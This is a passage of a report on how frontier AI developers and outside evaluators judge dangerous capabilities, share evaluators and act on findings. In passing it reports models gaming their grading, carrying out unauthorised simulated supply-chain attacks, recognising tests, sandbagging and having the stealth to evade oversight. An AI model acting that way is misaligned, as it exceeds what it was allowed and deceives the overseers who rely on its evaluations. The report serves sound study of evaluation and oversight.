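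The biology record broadly fits this. All three companies' models improved on at least some tests. Anthropic kept the claim for Sonnet 4 while giving it up for Opus 4, which suggests that it was responding to a difference between the models and not just to a change in the public mood. But the improvements don't explain exactly when each company gave up the claim. ChatGPT agent was only slightly better than o3, so OpenAI could have made the same decision a few months earlier or later. Opus 4 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7 on the questions from biosecurity staff, 17 against 18.

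The case for a real increase is much stronger for hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. Those figures come from one shared evaluator, but there is other evidence. Google's own exercises showed a steep rise, Epoch found a jump in exploitation, and models from four developers broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests. It is hard to think of one measurement error that would produce all of these results.

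The timing fits less well. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, competitors should have matched it around November, on average. Yet by May, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's longest tasks. Those tasks were too easy to show which model was better, so OpenAI may have been level with Anthropic or still some way behind.

### Did a shared test or evaluator drive the decisions?

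In biology, SecureBio is the obvious candidate for a shared cause, because all three companies used its virology questions. Anthropic noted that major developers shared the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. If this test had driven the decisions, each company should have given up its claim soon after its models passed the test's threshold.

Scores on this test can't explain why developers changed their minds in one particular summer, because every recent model passes it. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average, and Anthropic released it without the stronger protections. Sonnet 4 also beat that average, and Anthropic still made the inability claim. At OpenAI, even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average on the company's version of the questions. Google reached different conclusions about Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think, although the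 two models scored about the same.

The companies also relied on different evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much a model helps people with a biological task. OpenAI's July system card then described a shorter comparison, in which novices took hour-long quizzes with and without ChatGPT agent, and reported no large effect. But OpenAI tested the product with its safeguards on, so the result couldn't show what the model would do without them.

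Outside experts probably influenced what the companies looked for more than what they found. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and a wider group of specialists at a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised. OpenAI's reviewers also included people from SecureBio. The companies' original thresholds all concerned models helping people who lack expertise or resources. If the experts misjudged what stops such people, all three companies could have set their thresholds in the wrong place, even with perfect measurements of their models.

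Most experts whom Anthropic surveyed thought practical laboratory skill matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier may be overstated. If it is a serious barrier, models that only give good written answers are less dangerous than they look, and the 2025 decisions may have been a shared false alarm. If it isn't, the companies may have kept their claims too long, which would have been a shared miss. Ho and Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, took the Opus 4 decision as a reason to ask whether developers' tests measure the risk from amateurs at all.

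A laboratory trial could help settle this, and the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for one. Panoplia Laboratories randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with only the internet, and measured how well they did in a physical laboratory. Google considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Such a trial is better evidence than another written test, but it is expensive, so several developers are likely to cite the same one. A flaw in its design would then weaken all their conclusions.

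No single test seems to have driven the hacking decisions either. Anthropic and OpenAI used public exercises alongside tests made for them, while Google relied mainly on its own tests. The thresholds are again less independent than the scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in the same month that OpenAI first treated a model as High, described an "emerging industry consensus" among the Forum's members on core thresholds for hacking and how to test for them.

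### Did the companies follow one another?

If Anthropic's decision made OpenAI and Google more cautious, we would expect them to act soon after it, on weaker evidence, and in similar terms. Their decisions fit that pattern. OpenAI's came about two months after Anthropic's, and Google's two weeks after that. All three companies called their decisions precautionary. OpenAI had less evidence of a change in ability than Anthropic did, and Google reversed its position within months.

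But neither of the first two decisions began as a reaction. Anthropic had planned its protections since Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI said its biological safeguards built on more than a year of work. At most, Anthropic's announcement affected when OpenAI used safeguards it was already preparing.

Those preparations may explain the dates better than any of the three accounts does alone. A developer that gives up an inability claim needs some other reason to think its model is safe, usually its safeguards. If these aren't ready, it has to delay the release or find a way to keep the claim. A company therefore has a strong incentive to finish its safeguards before concluding that it can't rule out a capability. This need not be dishonest. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in 2025, the drawbacks of caution are bound to affect the decision, and they shrank sharply once the safeguards existed.

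The evidence that one company copied another's judgement is weaker for hacking. OpenAI had publicly predicted that it would cross its own threshold. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more strictly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google kept its inability claim for at least one model after Gemini 3 Pro. The companies' responses were more alike than their judgements. OpenAI offered vetted users access to advanced capabilities, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and Google also started with defenders. They may have learned this from one another, but it is also a natural way to release something that can both attack and protect computers.

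Real progress explains why all three companies came close to their biological thresholds in 2025, but caution and the readiness of safeguards mostly explain when they gave up the inability claim. Their statements that they couldn't rule out the danger are therefore much weaker evidence of it than three independent discoveries would be. For hacking, the evidence of real ability is strong enough that the conclusion would hold even if one of the shared sources turned out to be wrong.

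### The inability claims that remain in late 2026

Developers have mostly given up inability claims at the lower thresholds for biology and hacking, but they still make them for more extreme abilities and for risks that come from AI itself. The table lists the main claims they still make, each with the most recent model for which it is clearly documented.

| Claim | Developer and model | Outside evaluators |
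|---|---|---|
| The model can't automate AI research | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2; OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol; Google, Gemini 3 Pro | One: METR, which tested the first two and built a test that Google used |
| It can't replace the specialists needed for a new biological or chemical weapon | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Two named firms, Dyno and Frontier Design Group, and an unnamed panel |
| It can't carry out the most advanced hacking operations alone | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | None named in the system card |
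| It can't evade oversight well enough to cause severe harm | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Google's own tests supply the scores; Apollo also assessed the model |

MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the claim about new weapons, noted that this evidence depended on human judgement and that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for the threshold in May 2026. As developers release new models more often, they may find it hard to get experts to judge each one.

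Google has the most explicit inability argument for loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. It argues, as it also did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that its models lack the combination of stealth and awareness of their situation that they would need to cause severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, the same scores as Deep Think. Google considers these tests exploratory and hasn't tied them to a formal limit on acceptable risk. It has continued to develop the approach, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes stealth among its capability levels.

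The argument will get harder to make as models become more aware of their situation. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised its tests, which is one form of that awareness. A model that is good enough at stealth could also hide that ability. Most outside work on this risk, including Apollo's, is about what models choose to do rather than what they can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), for example, reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

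Competitors share the claim about AI research more widely than any other, but its support comes from the fewest outside sources. METR tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Google's evidence for Gemini 3 Pro included RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. The model's overall score on it was substantially below Google's alert threshold. Each company also has private evidence from its own staff, which a mistake by METR wouldn't affect. But if METR's idea of AI research leaves out something important, outsiders have no other group's measurements to compare with METR's.

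Several developers giving up this claim at once would also be harder to interpret than it was in biology. In 2025, researchers could see that the shared virology test hadn't driven the decisions, because the companies had published other results and models had passed the test long before. Much of the evidence on automated AI research is secret, and the public part comes largely from METR. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced in the same month that they could no longer rule out automated research, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the three companies had observed it themselves or were relying on the same report.

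## Whether shared findings lead to shared action

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided for themselves when to stop ruling out that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a common judgement, one trusted evaluator or a group of governments would test every leading model by the same method, and all the developers would respond to the findings. A mistake by that evaluator could then mislead everyone. The argument for accepting this risk has five premises:

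- People can compare results that come from one evaluator, and so see which models are most dangerous.
- Developers can't choose the most lenient tester.
- When the evaluator improves its method, the improvement reaches every developer.
- Governments can test models with classified knowledge that private evaluators lack.
- A warning about every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage, so they can all afford to act on it.

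Good tests protect nobody unless someone acts on the results, so the argument depends most on the claim about disadvantage.

### One scale for competing models

In July 2026, the British and American governments, through AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared its hacking ability with that of other developers' models.

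In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. No developer's system card includes a comparison like this, in which independent testers evaluate several companies' models.

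The comparison was still uneven. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas for the other models they used more tasks in more areas. A model that fails all of 41 tasks could still have a success rate of up to 7 percent on similar ones.

The most worrying result was that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it access to the network. If its true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator who made only five attempts would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing no success. But the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a success there may exaggerate what the model could do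 to a real company.

AISI and CAISI published a single set of results for Kimi K3, as they had for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so their joint assessment should count as one evaluation. If they had tested Kimi K3 separately, a mistake by one of them might have shown up as a disagreement between their results.

Scores are much harder to compare when they come from the developers. Anthropic's ExploitBench score for Mythos 5.1, for example, is an average number of steps out of 16. Readers can't reliably compare it with Kimi K3's 32 percent without checking that the testers used the same settings and scoring.

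### Who picks the tester

Developers mostly do, because they hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. Developers ran 68 percent of them internally. The few visible outside evaluators recurred across developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Competing developers therefore already share evaluators, but largely because they chose the same ones. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes an evaluator under contract to the developer as a second party and only an independent one as a third party.

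If developers can leave a shared evaluator, they can still shop for a lenient result, as issuers of mortgage securities shopped for credit ratings. The Illinois law on audits doesn't stop them from leaving. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have independent compliance audits and publish summaries, but the developers commission the audits themselves. A compliance audit also doesn't have to include a new test of what the model can do.

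Released models are an exception, because an evaluator can test them without asking for early access, though by then it's too late for the results to stop the release. AISI and CAISI published their results a week after Kimi K3's release, and Moonshot couldn't have avoided scrutiny by hiring a friendlier firm.

### How better methods spread

Governments have made more progress in agreeing on how to evaluate models than on what to conclude about them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has since refocused on the science of evaluation.

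The network met in Seoul in July 2026, as it completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises evaluators to define what they want to learn, choose suitable benchmarks, keep the model's settings and the scoring comparable, improve their elicitation over repeated rounds, and keep proper logs. The guide is for outside evaluators in general, so a small firm can benefit from what the institutes have learned.

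AISI also gives away much of its software. In 2026 it released parts of the research software behind its evaluations, along with Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, and optstop, which calculates when further runs are no longer worthwhile. AISI's research on computing budgets seems to have influenced its joint work with CAISI, in which they allowed Kimi K3 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. They would probably have missed the model's one success with the much smaller limits that were once common.

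Improvements in testing for the most dangerous abilities are likely to spread least. In a paper published around the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material about weapons, hacking and ways around safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers, and developers might accidentally train models on published test questions. The restriction makes sense, but an evaluator outside the trusted group may keep using a weak test long after the institutes have found a better one.

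The guide also shouldn't count as ten separate opinions. CAISI (2026) noted after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The Seoul guide builds on guidance from the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers contribute too. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI offered lessons that it hoped would inform emerging standards. OpenAI probably knows better than anyone how to get its models to perform well, but if standards adopted those lessons, outsiders would be checking the company partly by methods it had recommended.

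At the same time, France's institute gave advice more directly related to action. It recommended that evaluators with limited resources first decide whose decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. The Seoul guide's topics don't include what developers or governments should do when a model does well on a dangerous task. Two countries could therefore follow the guide exactly, get the same score and respond differently.

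### What secret knowledge adds

Government evaluators may know which step in making a weapon stops most people, or which methods a hostile state uses. That knowledge lets them write better tests and recognise dangerous answers that a private evaluator would overlook. This is probably their greatest advantage in biology, where useful details are hard to discuss openly.

Officials first need a way to test a model privately. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can normally see what a tester types, so officials might have to reveal secrets to the company. A pilot involving Google DeepMind suggests a solution. MINT Research quotes three of the company's staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this guarantee to matter most for hacking tests and evaluations by government bodies.

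Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. If allied governments rely on the same faulty intelligence about what attackers can do, they will agree on the same wrong conclusion, and no independent researcher will be able to examine why. Even unclassified government work can be hard to check. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework.

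Governments also have interests beyond measurement. CAISI says it will advocate for American interests in the international network. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The White House seemed worried that the model's hacking abilities might reach the wrong people, but also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. A competitor that knew only about the request couldn't tell how much of it was a judgement about danger, so it could hardly decide whether its own model needed the same restriction.

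### How often anyone responds

Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* in November 2026. It is the broadest attempt to find out what happens after an outside evaluator reports a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading models, and then narrowed down those findings.

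To count as trackable, a finding had to be adverse, come from empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe what could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings. The figures on company responses cover 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
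|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Trackable adverse findings | 211 |
| Trackable findings with documented policy uptake | 40 |
| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public company response | 154 |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings (14 percent).

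Companies may have acted on many more. A problem that a developer fixed but discussed only with the evaluator would still count among the 154. The developer might stay silent because describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. The fix might also be part of the next model's training, which addresses so many things at once that nobody attributes the change to one report. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, the total with some response would be 57 percent, but the public record would look the same as if they had fixed none.

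The count could also overstate how well the companies responded, because a measure that a company announces may not work. The Belfer researchers rightly conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This lack of evidence is a serious failure of accountability, but it doesn't show that developers ignored 86 percent of the dangers reported to them.

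The figures for governments are easier to interpret because binding rules and orders are usually public, although officials can also act informally, as in the request about Mythos. The single binding case among 211 findings suggests that governments have rarely forced anyone to act on an evaluation.

The study selected findings by judging hazards against the developers' own frameworks, which is fair to the companies because they can't complain that someone else chose the standard. But if all the frameworks leave out the same route to harm, a finding about it might be left out of the 211. The study would then miss the cases in which the developers' shared assumptions were most wrong.

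### When a warning concerns several developers

The study's headline figures combine findings about one developer with findings about several, so they can't show whether competitors acted together. AISI's work on unauthorised attacks is one case to examine.

After the July incident in AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic and OpenAI both knew that their models might act against real people and organisations without permission, but their next models changed in opposite directions. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the company's own simulations. But on 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with something it depends on, such as software.

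The next models did not all improve after the shared warning. This is imperfect evidence of the developers' willingness to respond, because OpenAI may have done most of GPT-6 Astra's training before the incident, and Anthropic and AISI used different simulations.

Acting on a shared warning can hurt some companies more than others. Restricting a model's hacking ability hurts a developer that sells mainly to programmers more than one that sells a general chatbot, because finding and fixing bugs takes much of the same skill. Not all companies welcome common rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed such a body, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

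Some competitors will also ignore the warning. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. The institutes had not recommended against this, and Moonshot could fairly point out that they had judged its model significantly weaker than the American ones.

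If American developers restrict a capability together, rivals outside the agreement can catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which gives a rough idea of how long catching up takes. The leaders would therefore lose little of their advantage over open models if a joint restriction lasted a few weeks, but could lose all of it if the restriction lasted a year.

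American competition law is another obstacle. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay products could count as one even if the companies made it for safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a lawsuit by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one.

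The consumers have only made an allegation, but the case gives companies a reason to be careful about what they discuss. If an evaluator is free to publish, a public report could help, because each developer can read it and decide separately what to do. That is probably safer legally than a private meeting where competitors agree on a response.

### What evaluators may publish or pass on

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

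According to those sources, the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable when a handful of organisations work for several competitors. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company would want to keep a new training technique secret if it made a model much better at hacking, but people should also be warned about it.

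Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies defended their practices. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, while it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports, but said that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

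Company review was already common. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement that let evaluators publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) explains that OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They said they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified. Readers have to trust them on this, but at least know that OpenAI asked for changes.

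Confidentiality can also prevent an evaluator from warning its other clients. Suppose an evaluator works inside developers A and B under separate agreements. At A, it discovers that a secret training method makes models give up early on hacking exercises they could have completed. It knows that B uses the same method, so B's clean result is probably wrong too. But it can't explain this to B without revealing how A trains its models. It could redesign its tests for B's next model without saying why, but B would still have no reason to recheck the models it has already released. Developer C, which hired a different evaluator, wouldn't learn about the problem.

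The evaluator could ask A for permission, but A gains little by helping a competitor, and the request might reveal that B has the same problem. Leaving A's name out of the warning protects A only if the evaluator has enough other clients that B can't tell which one is meant. If A and B are the only clients, B will know that the warning is about A.

An evaluator can warn developers more freely about a fault in its own tools, because the warning need not reveal a client's secrets. Irregular, for instance, told OpenAI about its own faulty test environment within two days of hearing from Anthropic. Problems are hardest to report when an evaluator can recognise them only by comparing confidential information from several developers, and a shared evaluator is the only outsider likely to notice them.

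Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely and keep one person's misunderstanding from affecting two assessments. But it would remove the people best placed to notice that two competitors had the same problem. The developers could instead examine each other's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A deal between two companies would still leave every other developer to find the problem for itself.

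## Proposals for making evaluations less alike

Warning other developers about a shared mistake is slow, and confidentiality can prevent it, so it would be better to have fewer such mistakes. Some proposals would change who does the testing, and others how they do it. A few would make each evaluation more accurate but could also make evaluations more alike.

### Grading an audit's independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would instead give each audit three grades from 0 to 3.

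| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same AI model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different vendor, model family and tools | Signed records that nobody can alter later without detection |
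| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Records that even the provider could not have fabricated |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an average would hide a single weakness. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the audited company's own model as its checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one weakness is enough for someone who wants an undeserved clean result. An auditor under the company's control will approve any result, a checker built on the same technology misses the same problems as the audited system, and altered records can support any conclusion.

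Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol has seven steps. The auditors list the components of both systems, record who pays and controls whom, compare the technology, grade the records, probe the system, have a named person reach the conclusion, and publish all three grades. If either side won't disclose what its system is built on, the technology grade can't exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to contest this rule.

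In one hypothetical case, a company audits an AI agent that checks invoices. For the kinds of fault the agent was worst at catching, an outside firm using the agent's own model family would catch and report 8.9 percent of the faults it had missed. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records would catch and report 51.6 percent. These figures follow from assumed values, so they aren't evidence about any real audit, but they suggest that changing an evaluator's tools may achieve more than changing the evaluator. They also show a flaw in the weakest-link rule, which gives the internal team an overall grade of only 1, although it does better than an audit with grade 2 in everything (45.8 percent).

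A company that applied the grades to its own records found another gap. Its software had read some web pages only up to a size limit, so the records were authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander now want auditors to state whether each observation ran to completion. Evaluators of AI capabilities have the same problem when a genuine transcript is cut off at a token limit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote the protocol for audits of AI agents, but it could apply to capability tests too. In Anthropic's ExploitGym runs, for example, the model under test judged its own break-ins, so the runs would get a 0 for shared technology. The protocol doesn't compare evaluators with one another. One evaluator could get top grades at four developers and still make the same mistake at all of them. To catch this, somebody would have to compare the evaluators' lists of tools and methods.

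### A second evaluator who works blind

A more direct remedy than grading evaluations is to bring in a second evaluator that chooses its own methods and doesn't see the first one's results until it has written down its conclusions. The second evaluator then can't borrow the first one's tasks or stop early because the first found nothing. Either evaluator should still report urgent findings immediately.

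Keeping evaluators blind to each other's work removes errors that come from copying, but not those that come from the difficulty of the job, which is why Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without seeing each other's programs. It also doesn't help when both evaluators rely on the developer. OpenAI gives its evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent. This probably prevents many misses, but evaluators who test only with Codex could all miss an ability that doesn't show up there. A blind evaluator could try its own methods first and read the guidance afterwards.

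Part of this idea has support. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for companies to use several evaluators and encourages the evaluators to say where their conclusions differ, but it doesn't ask for them to work blind.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, to the classified American tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The research centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities, though the extra step would take time. Their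 long working relationships with the security agencies make them practical to use, but they may share the agencies' assumptions. If they only reran the agency's tests, they would catch errors in how those tests were run but would not notice if a necessary test was missing.

A second evaluator also lets a developer choose between findings and publicise the milder one, much as banks shopped for credit ratings. One answer is to announce each evaluation before it starts, so that everyone can see if a report never appears. Another is to take the choice away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*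 (2026).

### Testing the evaluators

To measure how often AI evaluators miss the same capability, a neutral body could prepare models with hidden abilities, mix them with ordinary ones, and give them all to several evaluators without saying which is which. Taylor and colleagues did this with a single team of testers in their sandbagging experiment. With three or more teams, the body could also count the abilities that all of them missed. The ordinary models would show how often each team raised false alarms, a figure that Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish alongside their detection rate.

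The number of models needed is large but manageable. If an evaluator finds all of 29 hidden abilities, it can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of abilities like those. Suppose three evaluators each miss 10 percent. If their errors are independent, there is only a 3 percent chance that all three miss the same one of the 29. If a shared fault makes all three fail together 8 percent of the time, the chance is 91 percent. A study of this size could therefore distinguish a serious shared fault from none. However, Taylor and colleagues' testers spent up to 240 hours on five models, and at that rate 29 models would take each team nearly 1,400 hours.

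The method can only reveal blind spots that the organisers think to test for. They also couldn't safely give a model real knowledge of biological weapons, so they would have to use a harmless substitute, such as an invented laboratory procedure. An evaluator who finds the substitute may still miss the real knowledge. If the results became public, a developer could look up which evaluator misses the most and hire it. A minimum standard for evaluators would limit this.

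Outsiders have begun a more modest kind of check on developers' tests. In November 2026, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, described a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce is examining tests of how models tend to behave, but the same kind of review would work for tests of their capabilities.

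### Private tests and a common core

Carmakers strengthened the side of the car that they knew IIHS would hit. Private or frequently changed tests would make it harder for AI developers to do something similar, even by accident. OpenAI recommends private or new tasks for a different reason, that a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. Having seen the answers makes a model look more capable than it is, so this undermines a claim of inability less than a developer's preparation for the test does.

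Changing the questions doesn't help if the same people write the new ones with the same idea of what is dangerous. Writing new questions also takes scarce experts away from other work, and the questions don't stay useful for long. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The main objection to these proposals is that they make results harder to compare. If every model faces different tasks, a higher score could mean a more capable model or an easier test. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to the Inspect software, it dealt with this problem by retesting models under the new conditions. Retesting works for an occasional change, but it would be costly every month.

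OpenAI distinguishes two purposes of evaluation. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup they can. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the software condensed the record of the model's earlier steps, which a fixed setup might not do.

This suggests giving every model a common core of tests, plus tests that separate evaluators design for each developer. In the earlier example, four developers share one evaluator, which has an 8 percent chance of missing a capability in all four models. Suppose each developer adds its own tester, which is much less reliable and misses the capability 30 percent of the time. If the testers' errors are independent of each other and of the shared evaluator's, the chance that the capability goes undetected in all four models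 falls to less than 0.1 percent. The chance that it goes undetected in at least one model falls from 16 percent to about 8.5 percent.

Full independence is unlikely, since some capabilities are hard for everyone to find. But even if the separate testers all failed in half of the cases where the core failed completely, the chance that nobody noticed would fall from 8 percent to about 4 percent. The core would keep models comparable, and the separate tests might catch what it leaves out.

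Nobody appears to have tested whether such a mixture catches more in practice. OpenAI's Codex baseline resembles a common core, but OpenAI chose it and it covers only OpenAI's models. The calculation assumes that the core stays as good when some of its staff and money go elsewhere, and it ignores the extra false alarms. The right balance depends on whether the greater danger is a single missed model, which favours spending on the core, or a capability that everyone misses, which favours the separate tests.

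### Deeper access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a phrase in the EU's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. The matching is their own judgement, not an official reading.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or low-risk model | "Best practice" |
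| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Giving evaluators more access addresses the errors they share because their access is limited. They can train the model on the test tasks to counter sandbagging, and they don't have to take the developer's scores on trust. But a developer may give this much access to very few organisations, so each evaluation might improve while the number of evaluators shrinks.

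Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators much deeper access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators.

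OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the evaluators as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions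 whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

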